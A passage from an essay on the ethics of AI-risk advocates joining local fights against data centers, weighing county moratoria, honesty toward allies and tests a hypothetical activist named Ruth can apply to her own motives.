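No public body now decides how fast AI develops. The companies do, and they already use local government to their advantage by choosing counties and states that will approve their data centers quickly. In September Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both said that the industry should control its pace, but voters can't make them do it. When Congress doesn't act, opponents can reasonably use the lawful powers that remain. A state legislature that thinks counties have gone too far can usually override them.

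Counties have made such decisions before. In 1983 Suffolk County, New York, concluded that it couldn't safely evacuate residents after an accident at the Shoreham nuclear plant and refused to take part in emergency planning. The finished plant never went into commercial operation. However, the county gave its real reason, and the danger was local. Ruth's data center would put her county at no more risk from superintelligence than any other county faces.

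The case against is that county commissioners answer to a small number of voters, who elected them to look after roads and schools. People elsewhere who would benefit from better AI have no vote. If hundreds of counties refuse, the country ends up with a national policy that nobody debated or enacted. Congress has also not been entirely silent. In December it passed BAAJA to speed up construction, though it left local zoning alone. Jacobin calls moratoria an attempt to turn the familiar "not in my backyard" methods of delay and red tape against AI. Schneier and Sanders, in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, accept that local objections are legitimate but worry that they distract people from the power of AI companies. (The second writer is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.)

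The strongest objection is to advocates who say the public should decide about AI but fight data centers at zoning hearings, where the public decides about setbacks and generators and the question of AI never comes up. In Asterisk, Nat Purser gives the example of Senator Sanders, who cited Denver's moratorium as support for his bill, although Denver had acted over land use and electricity. Treating the city's vote as a vote on AI safety attributes to its residents an opinion they hadn't expressed.

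Local governments can openly take a position on a national danger. As mayor of Burlington in 1982, Sanders wrote to President Reagan that nuclear weapons could destroy all life on the planet. That November, voters in several states approved nonbinding measures calling for a freeze on nuclear weapons. Ruth's county could decide the permit on land-use grounds and separately ask its voters whether Congress should pause frontier AI. The ballot question would have no legal force, but it would show what voters thought about AI.

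A county's refusal to allow a data center is legitimate when the county has its own reasons for it, even if some supporters hope it will slow AI nationally. But the county has authority over land use, not the pace of AI, so advocates shouldn't present its refusal as a public decision about how fast AI should develop.

### Disagreement inside the AI-risk movement

Masley makes the fullest case against repeating false or exaggerated claims. He argues that AI-risk advocates already ask people to believe something that sounds like science fiction, so listeners who catch them in a simple error about water will assume the rest is invented too. He also thinks false claims attract the wrong allies, because someone who believes AI is useless and wastes water has little reason to fear that it will become powerful.

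Masley's more practical worry is that voters may see a candidate who wants to ban data centers as tougher on AI than one who wants to regulate dangerous models. Legislators who have passed a moratorium may also feel that they have dealt with AI. But he does not want to shun people who believe the water claims, and he thinks a national moratorium with strict export controls might be good policy.

He says he knows of no AI-safety group that spreads the false statistics, and that nobody senior in the movement has asked him to stop correcting them. This is the impression of one insider who admires the community. But he has spent a year and a half publicly undermining a popular argument against data centers, so he would probably have heard complaints from any group that relied on it.

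Other advocates are more willing to use the data-center fight. When Sanders announced his bill, some people worried about AI welcomed it in an online discussion as a public signal that the race to build superintelligence was wrong, even if it slowed the race only a little. One argued that the race would largely end if every country stopped building data centers. Another was glad of the bill but wanted to disavow early any beliefs he might find politically convenient to endorse.

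These positions conflict less over honesty than over strategy. The bill lists AI risk among its reasons, so its supporters in that discussion didn't need to pretend that they cared mainly about water. Purser and Masley would still object that the bill mixes separate problems or distracts from better laws. An advocate can agree with them and still support the bill without deceiving anyone.

### Whether the alliance would survive disclosure

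The most useful test is for Ruth to imagine telling her neighbors that she wants to slow AI everywhere, and that she'd oppose the data center even if it were silent, used no water and paid for its own power. Many of them would probably still want her vote. Some might ask her not to speak for the group, and a few might leave because they like AI and only object to having a data center next door. If she expects most of them to feel used, she has been relying on them not knowing her reasons.

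They owe her the same honesty. If they plan to drop their opposition once the developer pays for quieter generators, she should know that before she spends a year helping them.

At the national level, the Sanders bill openly gives humanity's safety as one of its reasons, and Food & Water Watch still promotes it. The group's leaders clearly know that their allies include people who fear superintelligence. Residents who sign a petition against one campus may not know this.

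Ruth can also test her own honesty when the developer makes an offer. If she argued about water and the developer switches to dry cooling, she should tell the board that this meets her objection, and then say why she still wants a refusal. If she instead dropped the subject of water and started on traffic, it would suggest she had picked each complaint for its usefulness.

Finally, Ruth can ask how she would judge the same behavior in someone she opposes. A gas producer's lobbyist might go to a hearing on a wind farm, introduce himself as a local bird lover, and talk only about birds. His figures on bird deaths may be correct, and the board should consider them, but Ruth would still want to know who he worked for.
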